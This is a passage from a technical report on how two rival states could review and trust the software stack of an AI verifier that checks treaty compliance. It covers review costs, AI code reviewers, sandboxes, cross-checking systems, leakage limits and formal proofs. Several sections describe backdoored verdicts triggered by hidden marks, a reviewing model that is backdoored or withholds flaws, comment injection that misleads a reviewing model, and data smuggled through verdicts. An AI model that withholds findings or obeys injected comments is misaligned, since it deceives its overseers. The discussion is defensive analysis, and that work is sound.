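| vLLM | April 2026 | 0.56 million | Assumes that all the tests are in Python |
| Total | | 31.4 million | |

The total leaves out the Python interpreter, the C library, the boot firmware and dozens of Python packages. It also leaves out compilers such as GCC and LLVM, which each have millions of lines.

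### Shipped, compiled and executed code

An inference server does not use most of the Linux source. In *What Stable Kernel Should I Use?* (2018), Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, wrote that an average laptop uses around 2 million lines of it. Much of the rest consists of drivers for other hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics processors alone has about 6.35 million lines, according to sk, and a server with NVIDIA GPUs can leave it out. A confidential VM has only a few virtual devices, so 2 million lines is a reasonable guess for a Linux kernel compiled for it, though a general-purpose distribution compiles far more.

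NVIDIA's modules shrink less. A server with no screen doesn't need the display module, which has about 85,000 lines. If the two states keep all of PyTorch and vLLM, the compiled stack is roughly 5 million lines, about a sixth of what the projects ship.

A running server uses even less code. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes a tool that records which functions a program calls during a trial run and then blanks out the others. In one test, vLLM 0.6.3 served a Llama 2 model on an H100 GPU and loaded 170 shared libraries (files of compiled code) totaling 4,068 megabytes.

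| Type of code in the 170 libraries | Size | Share the tool could remove |
|---|---|---|
| CPU functions | 872,000 functions | 93% |
| CPU code | 726 MB | 66% |
| GPU code | 2,104 MB | 68% |

The researchers reran their workloads with the reduced libraries and got essentially the same results. Across the workloads, over 80% of the GPU code sections that the tool removed were for other GPU generations.

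They also compared which functions different workloads used in PyTorch's main GPU library. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of functions, pairs of workloads scored between 0.73 and 0.96 for CPU functions but only 0.06 to 0.42 for GPU kernels. If two states later switched to a different model, they could therefore reuse most of their review of the library's CPU code, but they would have to review many new GPU kernels.

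Reviewing only the 7% of functions that ran would be a mistake, because a trial run shows only how the server handles the trial's requests. Error-handling code may not run, and neither would twenty malicious lines triggered by a certain phrase. Reviewers can safely skip the unused code only if the builder removes it from the image, which would also remove many ordinary vulnerabilities. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) attributed between 66% and 99% of the vulnerabilities in machine-learning containers to unused code.

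Nobody outside NVIDIA can count the lines of code in its closed libraries, so we can only judge their size from the files. PyTorch 2.6 downloads compressed packages of 363 megabytes for cuBLAS and 665 megabytes for cuDNN. Instructions for Intel and AMD processors average about four bytes each, so the 726 megabytes of CPU code in the vLLM test would hold around 180 million instructions, including both open-source and closed-source code.

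These files are also growing. The compressed size of NVIDIA's vLLM container, which packages the engine with the libraries it needs, rose from 5.51 gigabytes in December 2025 to 9.46 gigabytes in July 2026.

### The cost of reading it

The time that a review takes is

`hours = L × n / r`

where L is the number of lines, n the number of times that reviewers go through them, and r the number of lines one person reviews in an hour. The table assumes one pass, 200 lines an hour and a working year of 1,800 hours.

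| What the reviewers read | Lines | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole source of the stack | 30 million | 150,000 | 83 |
| Only the compiled part | 5 million | 25,000 | 14 |
| A small program | 10,000 | 50 | 0.03 |

Inference engines can be relatively small. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 14,043 lines of engine and model code, which a single reviewer could read in two weeks. The engine still depends on an operating system, a GPU driver and a compiler.

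The rate of 200 lines an hour has some support. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyzed records from courses in which programmers reviewed their own work. Those who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half the defects in their code. A study of about 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco, published by the software firm SmartBear in 2006, recommended staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, when reviewers start to find fewer defects. If a reviewer can read carefully for only four hours a day, the figures in the last column double.

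Even so, the cost is modest for a government, and both states might pay it for an agreement they cared about. At $250,000 per person-year, one pass over 30 million lines would cost about $21 million, and 200 reviewers could finish it in five months.

The number of reviewers is a more serious problem than their salaries. At 200 lines an hour, one person covers 360,000 lines a year, or about 1% of the stack. Nobody would understand how all the parts work together, and an attacker can split a backdoor between parts that different people read, as the xz attacker did. The GPU's protection is particularly hard to divide up. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA kept older programs working by adding encryption to several existing data routes, each with its own format, so reviewing a single encryption module isn't enough.

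Reviewers also need the code to stay unchanged while they read it. vLLM (2026) reported 1,918 merged changes in June 2026, so a review of an ordinary release would be out of date before the team finished.

### How many flaws are left

Reviewers miss things. If the code has d flaws per line and each pass catches a share p of those that remain, the expected number left after n passes is

`flaws left = d × L × (1 − p)^n`

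The scanning company Coverity reported 0.59 defects per thousand lines in the open-source projects it examined for its 2013 report. Its tool misses some kinds of defect, so the true figure was higher, although many defects are of no use to an attacker. Kemerer and Paulk's result suggests that p is about one half. The next table uses these figures, with d rounded down to 0.5 per thousand lines, to show how many passes it takes to bring the expected number of defects below one.

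| Lines | Flaws at the start | Passes needed | Flaws left | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 15,000 | 14 | 0.9 | 1,167 person-years |
| 5 million | 2,500 | 12 | 0.6 | 167 person-years |
| 10,000 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 150 hours |

The full stack has 3,000 times as much code as the smallest program but takes 14,000 times as much work to review, because a larger codebase has more lines to read on each pass and needs more passes to reach the same standard.

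### Why more passes help less than the formula predicts

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another. Both assumptions are false, because some mistakes are obvious to most programmers and others depend on an interaction that hardly anyone would think of.

Suppose that half of the 2,500 flaws in the compiled stack are easy, with a 90% chance of discovery on each pass, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 50%, so the first pass finds as many flaws as before. After that, the results diverge quickly:

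| Passes | Left if all flaws are alike | Left if half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 313 | 913 |
| 6 | 39 | 664 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 353 |

Early review passes remove nearly all the easy flaws, leaving mostly hard ones for later passes. This happens even if the reviewers never speak to each other. The problem is worse when reviewers have similar training, because they tend to miss the same flaws.

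Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a closely related assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. The experiment tested writing code, not reviewing it, but reviewers have to reason through the same difficult cases.

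Two states might compare their findings to estimate how many flaws both have missed. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* flaws appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is *a* × *b* / *c*. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. A large overlap suggests that few flaws remain undiscovered.

With the mixture of easy and hard flaws, this estimate is far too low. Each team finds 1,250 flaws, and about 1,025 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 1,250 × 1,250 / 1,025, or 1,524. Together the teams have found 1,475 different flaws, so they conclude that 49 remain, but there are actually 1,025 left, nearly all of them hard. Two teams' lists can overlap heavily because both teams found the easy flaws, which makes them too confident that few flaws remain.

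### Flaws that somebody hid

The twenty malicious lines differ from a mistake because their author wants reviewers to miss them. The author can test drafts on colleagues until nobody notices anything odd. Reviewers may then be far less likely to catch the final version than an accidental flaw. The number of flaws per line hardly matters here, because the attacker needs only one.

The Underhanded C Contest, which invited programmers to write harmful code that looks innocent, once posed almost exactly the problem the two states face. The 2015 round, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was set in a scenario where two countries were checking a disarmament agreement. Contestants had to write a program that compares radiation measurements from a warhead with a reference and reports only whether they match. The program had to look honest but accept a fake. The winner, Linus Åkesson, used the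 same name for a different type of number in each of two files. Each file looked correct on its own, but when one part of the program passed the measurements to the other, the receiving part misread them.

The contest shows that a skilled author can hide a false verdict in a short program. It does not give a detection rate, since the judges knew that every entry contained a trick. Controlled tests are less alarming but also less relevant:

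- Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all of them, and experience did not reliably help. These were common types of web programming error, so a disguised backdoor would presumably be harder to find.
- In 2020, researchers from the University of Minnesota sent the Linux project a few deliberately flawed patches under false names. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later concluded that the maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid one. But the maintainers were looking at short, separate changes from strangers. They did not have to find the same lines among millions that they had already accepted.

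Neither result gives a value of p that a state could rely on for backdoors written by another state's best programmers. A state could estimate p better by testing its own reviewers. A separate team could hide, say, 50 backdoors in a copy of the code without telling the reviewers where or how many. Finding 45 would be encouraging, although it would only show how well the reviewers find the kinds of backdoors that team thought of. If they found only ten, then finding none in the real code would be weak evidence that it had none.

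### AI reviewers

AI models have changed the cost of reading code more than any other term in the formula. At ten tokens a line and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading 5 million lines once costs $250. A review also requires the model to trace functions across files, flag suspicious code and run tests. Even if that takes a hundred times as many tokens, a pass costs $25,000, while human reviewers would need 14 person-years.

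AI review has produced strong results on accidental flaws. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 C++ files from the Firefox browser. Mozilla received 112 reports and classified 22 of the bugs as security vulnerabilities, 14 of them serious. Years of expert review and automated testing had missed these flaws.

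In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code in real open-source projects for planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 flaws that DARPA had not known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The planted flaws imitated ordinary mistakes, so the result is little evidence of whether such systems can find backdoors that an expert has disguised.

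Binaries without source are harder to review. In *We hid backdoors in ~40MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra to find them* (2026), the software company Quesma gave models Ghidra, a free tool that translates machine code into something closer to source. Claude Opus 4.6 again did best, finding 49% of the backdoors. Many of the models also reported backdoors in clean programs. Newer models would very likely do better. Of the three tests, this one is the closest to reviewing NVIDIA's closed libraries, but some of those libraries are more than ten times as large as the test binaries.

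False alarms matter because a person usually has to deal with them. If a model raises one false alarm per thousand lines and an engineer needs two hours to dismiss each one, the 5-million-line stack would produce 5,000 false alarms and 10,000 hours of work, which would cost far more than running the model. The states can greatly reduce this work by requiring evidence for each reported flaw. In DARPA's contest, a system had to supply an input that triggered the flaw, and a computer can check such an input. This check works well for a bug that crashes the program, but less well for a backdoor that makes the inference engine return "compliant", because someone has to recognize that the verdict is wrong.

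#### Who gains more, reviewers or attackers?

On the optimistic view, AI makes large codebases reviewable. Each state could run hundreds of passes over the whole stack for less than a human team's salaries. A model can also track connections between parts that no single person has time to read. By searching thoroughly before launch, the states can permanently remove the flaws they find.

One reason for pessimism is that attackers have the same models and need only one usable flaw. Reviewers have to finish before launch, but an attacker can search the frozen release a year later with a much better model. The states would therefore have to repeat the search as models improve, even if the code hasn't changed. They also have a conflict of interest, because a state that finds an accidental flaw could keep it for use against the AI verifier instead of reporting it.

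AI also helps someone writing a backdoor, who can test each draft on the public models until none of them detects the backdoor. The states could make this harder by reviewing with models or instructions that the supplier has never had access to. They could also prefer older code, because nobody could have tested a file from 2023 against a model from 2026. Preferring older code fits well with a frozen release, but NVIDIA's newest GPUs need recent drivers.

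The optimistic view seems closer to the truth for accidental flaws, provided that both states keep searching, but there is too little evidence to support either view for deliberately hidden ones. A state should not rely on a clean report from an AI model instead of reducing the amount of code in which flaws could be hidden.

#### Trusting the reviewing model

A reviewing model can be compromised, like Thompson's compiler. Someone could have trained it to ignore any code that carries a certain mark, and nobody could find this by reading the weights. Someone could also mislead the model through the files under review, for example by adding a comment that a security team has already approved the next function, so the states should strip out comments before at least some of the review passes.

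A state can use a model's findings without trusting the model. If the model supplies an input that makes the inference engine leak data, engineers can run that input and see the leak. Code in which the model reports no flaws is harder to judge, because a model that withholds flaws it found gives the same report as one that found none.

Each state would therefore want to use a model that it controls, on its own machines, and preferably several models from different developers, so that a backdoor would have to get past all of them. But the models' errors would not be independent, because developers train them on much of the same public code and often by similar methods. Two models may therefore miss the same hard flaws, just as the students' programs failed on the same test cases. The states could measure this overlap by counting how many of the 50 planted backdoors that one model missed were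 found by the others.

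## Ways to make the trusted part smaller

Even a very expensive review of the 5-million-line compiled stack could miss a well-hidden backdoor. Two states could instead reduce the code they have to trust. How much they can cut depends on what they want to protect, because honest verdicts and the secrecy of each state's records have separate TCBs. An engine without network or disk access may be unable to leak the records, but it could still falsify every verdict.

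| Approach | What leaves the TCB for honest verdicts | What leaves the TCB for secrecy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write less code | Whatever the builders delete | The same | Fewer features and often less speed |
| Confine the large part | Almost nothing | The inference engine and its libraries | A sandbox that both states must trust |
| Check the large part from outside | The engine, libraries and GPUs, if separate systems do not fail alike | The same, if only a verdict can get out | Two or three complete systems |
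| Prove a part correct | The proved code, if the proof covers its results | The proved code, if the proof covers leaks | The proof, and a specification to review |

### Smaller engines and operating systems

Inference engines can be made much smaller. Nano-vLLM, written from scratch in imitation of vLLM, has about 1,200 lines of Python. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, reports a benchmark in which Nano-vLLM produced 1,434 tokens a second and vLLM produced 1,361, using a consumer graphics card and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The GPU finishes each step quickly with such a small model, so the engine's own overhead matters a lot. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the engines would compare on a model large enough to judge training logs.

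LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025) describes a compact version of SGLang with about 5,000 lines of Python. That count excludes FlashAttention-3 and FlashInfer, the two outside libraries that provide the engine's attention routines. The engine also compiles some GPU kernels while it runs. Replacing vLLM with an engine of this size would shrink the compiled stack by only about 11%, because PyTorch, the GPU driver and Linux would remain.

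Vosti, the 14,043-line engine mentioned earlier, goes further by including its own GPU kernels, which add 3,028 lines. It also never chooses between GPU kernels at run time, and rejects any configuration its developers have not prepared. Qin and colleagues compared it with vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which is meant to keep a request's result from depending on the other requests in the same batch. On an H200 GPU, Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as that mode, but more slowly than vLLM's normal mode. It also read prompts more slowly than vLLM or SGLang, which is a drawback for an AI verifier that would read long records and write very little.

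Operating systems are harder to shrink while a GPU is attached. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) counts about 1.5 million lines of code in the parts of Linux that a server needs if it supports only one family of processors and one AMD graphics card, with 40% of them in the graphics driver. NVIDIA's open modules are larger still. If the two states could accept CPU speeds, they could drop the driver and use a much smaller operating system.

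### A sandbox for the inference engine

Edgeless Systems considers it impractical to keep reviewing engines such as vLLM, because outside projects write them and update them often. Its design therefore leaves the engine out of the attestation. The engine runs in a gVisor sandbox inside the confidential environment. It can communicate only with the GPU and an encryption proxy, which ensures that everything passing in or out is encrypted.

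If the engine contained the twenty malicious lines that send conversations to an outside address, the sandbox would block the connection. The two states would therefore not need to review the engine, or the libraries that run with it in the sandbox, to keep conversations secret. They would still have to trust gVisor, the proxy, Linux and the GPU driver. The engine must be able to send commands to the driver, so a flaw in the driver could let the engine escape the sandbox.

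Now suppose the twenty lines make the engine return "compliant" for any file with a hidden mark. The engine receives the file through the proxy and returns a false verdict, which the proxy encrypts and delivers. This breaks none of the sandbox's rules, because they control only where data can go, not whether an answer is right.

Leaving the engine out of the attestation makes it harder to ensure honest verdicts, because the operator could replace the engine without changing the measurement. The two states could easily avoid this by measuring the engine and also running it in a sandbox.

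The sandbox also does not fully protect secrets, because an engine that handles both states' records could hide one state's secrets in an answer to the other. A long written answer can hide a lot of data, so the states would have to limit what the engine can return.

### Honeycomb and its successors

Mai and colleagues built Honeycomb, a 2023 research prototype, to remove the GPU driver from the TCB as well. They put the driver in a separate virtual machine (VM), where a small monitor inspects every command the driver sends to the GPU. Another monitor, in the application's own confidential VM, lets the application launch only GPU kernels that have passed a check.

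The check takes place when the application loads a GPU kernel. A program called the validator reads the machine code and works out which memory addresses it could access. Take a GPU kernel that fills a table with a number, using 128 groups of 256 threads. Thread t of group g writes four bytes at this address:

`base + 4 × (256 × g + t)`

The largest values are g = 127 and t = 255, so the last write begins 131,068 bytes after the base and the whole table takes up 131,072 bytes. The validator can verify that the GPU kernel stays within its own memory if that much space follows the base. The monitor then checks the actual base at every launch. Some addresses depend on data, for instance when a program looks up a position in one table to find an entry in another. The validator cannot calculate a range for these, so the developer has to add a check that runs on the GPU.

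Mai and colleagues counted 82,738 lines of code in Honeycomb's TCB, more than half of them in the Rust language's runtime library. The ordinary system had 1.5 million lines of Linux and 397,000 lines of AMD's GPU software. The language model BERT ran about 2% slower under Honeycomb, and across all 23 test applications the change in running time ranged from −11% to +27%. The team also found five bugs in AMD's driver.

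The line count seems too low for secrecy, though, because the application shares its confidential VM with a Linux kernel, which can normally read the application's memory. Mai and colleagues also describe the compilers as outside the TCB, but this is true only for isolation, because a GPU kernel that multiplies matrices wrongly still passes the check if it writes the result to the right place.

NVIDIA's confidential mode enforces isolation in hardware instead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* adds that the encryption also covers the links between GPUs, and that a GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. This protects large models from the host when they are spread over several GPUs, but the driver inside the confidential VM stays in the TCB, so Honeycomb's idea is still relevant. *WarpGuard* (2026) adds control-flow integrity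 to NVIDIA's compiled GPU code. This related protection is meant to stop an attacker from making a running program jump to the wrong instructions.

### Instructor and executor

The two states could also leave the large part unreviewed and check its answers. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes this for inspecting a rival's data centers. The inspected state claims that a certain model turned a certain input into a certain output. The inspecting state wants to repeat the calculation but has no AI accelerator that it trusts. Cankaya therefore splits the work between a minimal trusted device, the instructor, and a powerful untrusted machine, the executor:

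1. The instructor receives the input and the claimed output.
2. It sends the executor only the input.
3. The executor runs the model and returns a result.
4. The instructor compares the result with the claim.

Withholding the claim from the executor forces it to do the calculation, since a compromised executor could otherwise return the claim. The instructor only moves and compares data, so it can be very small. Cankaya cites TrustGuard as a precedent for small checking devices. TrustGuard repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before releasing any output, and its prototype needed 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

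An AI verifier can treat one system's verdict as a claim that another system has to match. Cankaya recommends at least three systems with different hardware, software and suppliers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. The verifier releases a verdict only if all of them agree, so a faulty or malicious system can block a verdict but cannot falsify one alone. This requires three sets of hardware, at least two separately written engines, and an investigation whenever the systems disagree.

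#### Shared code

The protection depends on the systems not failing in the same way. Suppose each of three systems has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor that makes it return "compliant" for marked files. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If half of each system's risk comes from code that all three share, the chance is about 5%, or about 50 times as high.

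Withholding the claim does not help against a shared backdoor, because the hidden mark is in the input and every compromised system reaches the same false verdict without it. Three servers that all ran vLLM on NVIDIA GPUs would add little protection against a backdoor in vLLM or the GPUs. Separately written engines would be much better, although Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests they would still share some mistakes. The model's weights have to be the same everywhere, so comparing systems cannot reveal a backdoor in the weights.

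#### Rounding differences

Honest systems can also disagree, because they may add numbers in a different order and round differently. Qin and colleagues tested whether vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave bit-for-bit identical next-token scores when the other requests in the batch changed. With the model Gemma3-4B and one common attention library, only 193 of 296 comparisons matched. Vosti's scores matched in all 5,488 of its comparisons, but it does not guarantee identical results on different hardware.

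Cankaya argues that a second system can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly if it is given the type of hardware, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs and the size of each batch. Of these, only the batch size changes while a server is running. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-parameter model with software that imitates a GPU's order of additions, but has not optimized the software for speed.

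The two states could instead compare only the final verdicts. A rounding difference would then change the result only if the model's output was close to the boundary between verdicts, and the states could agree to send such cases to human inspectors.

#### Checking the arithmetic directly

A trusted processor can also check a GPU's matrix multiplications with far less work than it would take to repeat them. The method, which the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, works even if every GPU has the same backdoor. Suppose the GPU claims that A × B = C. The trusted processor picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether

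`A × (B × r) = C × r`

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 1), B × r is (11, 15), and both sides of the equation equal (41, 93). If the GPU had changed the 50 to 51, the right-hand side would be (41, 94).

A wrong C passes one such check at most half the time, so it passes 20 checks less than once in a million attempts. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes 69 billion multiplications and 20 checks take about 1 billion. The check requires exact arithmetic, so the builders would have to convert the model's numbers to integers or allow a small tolerance, and an attacker could try to exploit that tolerance.

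The trusted processor would also have to do the rest of the model's calculations and exchange intermediate results with the GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) finds that directly reusing the division of work from older neural networks is inefficient for language models. It proposes Veriation, a system that reduces traffic between a TEE and a GPU.

### How much a one-bit verdict can leak

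All these systems see the records, so they have to sit behind a barrier that lets only the verdict out. Suppose the barrier releases one bit per query, "compliant" or "not compliant". Even if the entire inference stack is malicious, it can leak at most

`queries × log₂(possible answers)`

bits. For 10,000 queries with two possible answers, that is 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. This bound assumes that the timing of the answers carries no information.

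Ten thousand bits are too few to leak the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, which would take over 100 million times as many. But they could hold 39 encryption keys of 256 bits each, or a few pages of well-compressed English. The states should therefore keep keys and passwords out of the records they submit.

Small changes to the output make a noticeable difference:

| What the other state can observe in 10,000 queries | Most that can leak |
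|---|---|
| Two possible verdicts | 1,250 bytes |
| Two verdicts or an error | 1,981 bytes |
| Four possible answers | 2,500 bytes |
| Two verdicts, each after one of 16 distinguishable delays | 6,250 bytes |
| Two verdicts, with "not compliant" at most ten times | 14 bytes |

The second row matters because a malicious system can produce errors on purpose. Cankaya suggests that the states agree on a maximum number of errors and investigate if it is exceeded. With a limit of ten errors in 10,000 queries, the errors would add only about 100 bits to the original 10,000.

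For timing, Cankaya proposes a gateway that forwards messages in batches or at random times. The states could also release every verdict at a fixed hour. An optical splitter would give both states a copy of exactly what leaves.

The last row of the table is the most encouraging. If most records are compliant, a malicious system can return "not compliant" only a few times before somebody investigates. If it can return at most ten such verdicts across 10,000 queries, it can convey only about 111 bits by choosing which queries receive them.

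The barrier's design doesn't depend on how the engine works, so the TCB for secrecy can exclude the whole inference stack. But nobody outside learns why a record failed. Either state would probably want an explanation before accusing the other of cheating, and a written explanation of 2,000 characters could leak more information than all 10,000 verdicts combined. The states would need a separate procedure for those cases, perhaps one in which the accused state reads the explanation first.

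### Machine-checked proofs

The barrier and the instructor still have to work correctly. For programs this small, the states could not only review the code but also prove that it does what it should for every possible input. A simple program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof. People still have to read the specification, which defines what "correct" means, and trust the proof checker and the description of the hardware.

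The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, or an operating system kernel reduced to a few basic functions. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The kernel's correctness proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that later proofs cover confidentiality and integrity, which an AI verifier needs for secrecy.

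A formally verified microkernel can also confine unverified programs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes running AI agents and their tools in separate compartments, with seL4 controlling which tools each agent can use. On a standard set of attacks, the success rate fell from 48% to 7%. Some attacks can still succeed because a compartment does not prevent a program from misusing the access it legitimately has.

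#### What AI has changed

AI has made proofs of this kind much faster to produce. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The project took 102 days, including developing the proof framework. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 per line of kernel code, which is too many to write by hand.

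Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so the compiler leaves the TCB and connecting the proved source to the binary doesn't require a reproducible build. While working on the proof, they found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official description of the RISC-V processor, which the proof relies on.

The xv6 proof does not show that one program cannot learn another's secrets, or that the system will keep making progress. It also applies to RISC-V processors, while the confidential VMs described earlier run on AMD and Intel ones. Two states therefore could not simply adopt this proof, but it is good evidence that they could get one for a new small kernel in months.

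AI has also begun to prove parts of compilers correct. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 developed the proof for one stage of the CertiCoq compiler.

The states would have to watch the boundary between proved and unproved code. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote three proved programs, totaling 87,245 lines of Rust, that check the answers of untrusted mathematical solvers. One program passed its proof even though the code that printed its result could print the wrong verdict. Independent checks found the fault after the agents' own checks had missed it. An AI verifier with a similar fault could judge a record correctly and report the opposite.

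#### Proofs about GPU software

By late 2026, researchers could also prove useful facts about GPU kernels, though different tools prove different things:

| Tool | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SentryWard | The result matches a reference, whatever order the threads run in | Fixed input sizes, and arithmetic without rounding |
| KernelArmor | Memory accesses are valid, and threads do not interfere with each other | NVIDIA's cuBLAS library is correct |
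| Browne and colleagues' system | The result matches a PyTorch program, with rounding | Functions such as exponentials give the same values in both |
| Vosti | The same request always gives the same scores | The same model, software and hardware |

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) examined 189 configurations of GPU kernels from 12 widely used libraries and compilers. It verified 105, in a median time of 15 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. The findings led to fixes in vLLM, FlashInfer and two other projects. Many of these errors occur only when threads run in an unusual order, so ordinary tests rarely reveal them. Requiring fixed input sizes would be a small restriction for a frozen release, which could pad every record to one of a few agreed lengths.

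*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid et al., 2026) uses an AI model to write the annotations that a proof tool needs, and a separate check ensures that the model has not changed the code itself. In tests on 740 implementations, it established safety for 11.4% and reported potential bugs in 78.6%, at an average cost of $2.26 per GPU kernel. These results look worse than they are, because more than half of the reported bugs were integer overflows, some of which occur only with enormous inputs that an AI verifier could refuse. Of 28 production-grade implementations, 25 passed.

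As with Honeycomb, proving that a kernel is safe does not prove that its results are correct. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had AI agents write GPU kernels for 30 basic neural-network tasks and prove them equivalent to the original PyTorch programs, taking rounding into account. Kuiper, a language for writing GPU programs together with their proofs, can also establish correct results. But according to *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026), Kuiper does not rule out deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever, and programmers have to prove the final, heavily optimized version.

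Vosti's 64,952-line proof covers a whole engine but shows only that the engine is consistent. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy the same specification. An engine that always answered "compliant" to files with a hidden mark would satisfy it too. The proof also relies on a 17,182-line tool that checks the GPU kernels, and nobody has proved that tool correct.

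None of these proofs covers NVIDIA's driver, firmware or closed compilers. The xv6 project avoided trusting a compiler by working from a public description of the processor's instructions, but NVIDIA does not publish a full description of its GPUs' instructions. For the large part of the stack, proofs are therefore most useful for finding accidental errors.

The instructor is a much better candidate for a complete proof because it needs no GPU and its specification is short. It must release one bit, at the scheduled time, and only if all the systems agree. The states would need a proof that nothing else can leave the device. seL4 has a proof of this kind, but xv6 does not.

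## How two rivals could review and freeze the same software

Two states could prove a small gate or comparison device correct, but they would have to read and test most of the other software on an inference server. No two rivals are known to have done that together for software of this size. The closest case is a centre in Banbury, England, that began examining equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 2010 under an agreement with the British government.

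### Britain's Huawei centre

Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products it examined. The head of the NCSC chaired HCSEC's oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. They needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, which usually took six months to get, and one recruit who failed the check had to leave. Huawei approved the building as secure enough to hold all its source code. The cleared staff could therefore read the code without taking it off Huawei's premises.

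The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, or about one person-year for each. Its staff cannot have read all the code, since some Huawei systems have tens of millions of lines. The board acknowledged a year later, in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), that the analysts depended on tools that scanned each product as a whole. The analysts still reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in 2018. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects.

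#### Matching the source to the product

HCSEC also had to establish that phone companies were running the code it had read. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had sent only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei appears to have supplied the full code since 2017, but most builds still could not be matched. The HCSEC Oversight Board gave several reasons in 2019:

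- Huawei's build machines contained source files and other debris from earlier builds.
- Some of the old build tools gave results that varied from run to run or depended on environment variables.
- Some components had the same version number but significantly different contents.

By then, eight years after the first attempt, HCSEC had a repeatable build for only one product, a broadband head end (equipment at the provider's end of customers' broadband lines). Even for that product, the test allowed the two binaries to differ as long as they were equivalent. No British operator could install the matching version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

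The code was also hard to review. One version of Huawei's 4G base station software contained 70 full copies of the cryptographic library OpenSSL, spanning four versions, and 304 partial copies. A reviewer who found a flaw in one copy would have had to look for it in all the others. The next major version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. Two states could avoid a lot of reading by requiring a single copy of each library before the review begins.

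HCSEC also found definitions like this one:

`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

The safe function takes a limit, destMax, and does not copy more data than fits. With this definition, the compiler drops the limit and substitutes a call to the unsafe function. Anyone who reads only the original call sees a safety check that does not exist, so reviewers should also read the code after the compiler has made such replacements.

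#### What happened next

By the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified eight product builds. Its Oversight Board welcomed this but called the work "a bespoke project", because Huawei's ordinary build process did not produce matching binaries. Huawei also kept many versions of each product, so the centre had to analyze five versions of one 5G base station for four operators.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* again records eight matching builds, this time for 2020, but finds no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. Sanctions on Huawei by a third country, the United States, disrupted the arrangement. They also covered HCSEC and delayed some of its purchases of tools and equipment, so in November 2020 the centre moved to a new company outside the sanctions. The NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because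 the American rules would make those products harder to assess.

### How Huawei got its builds to match

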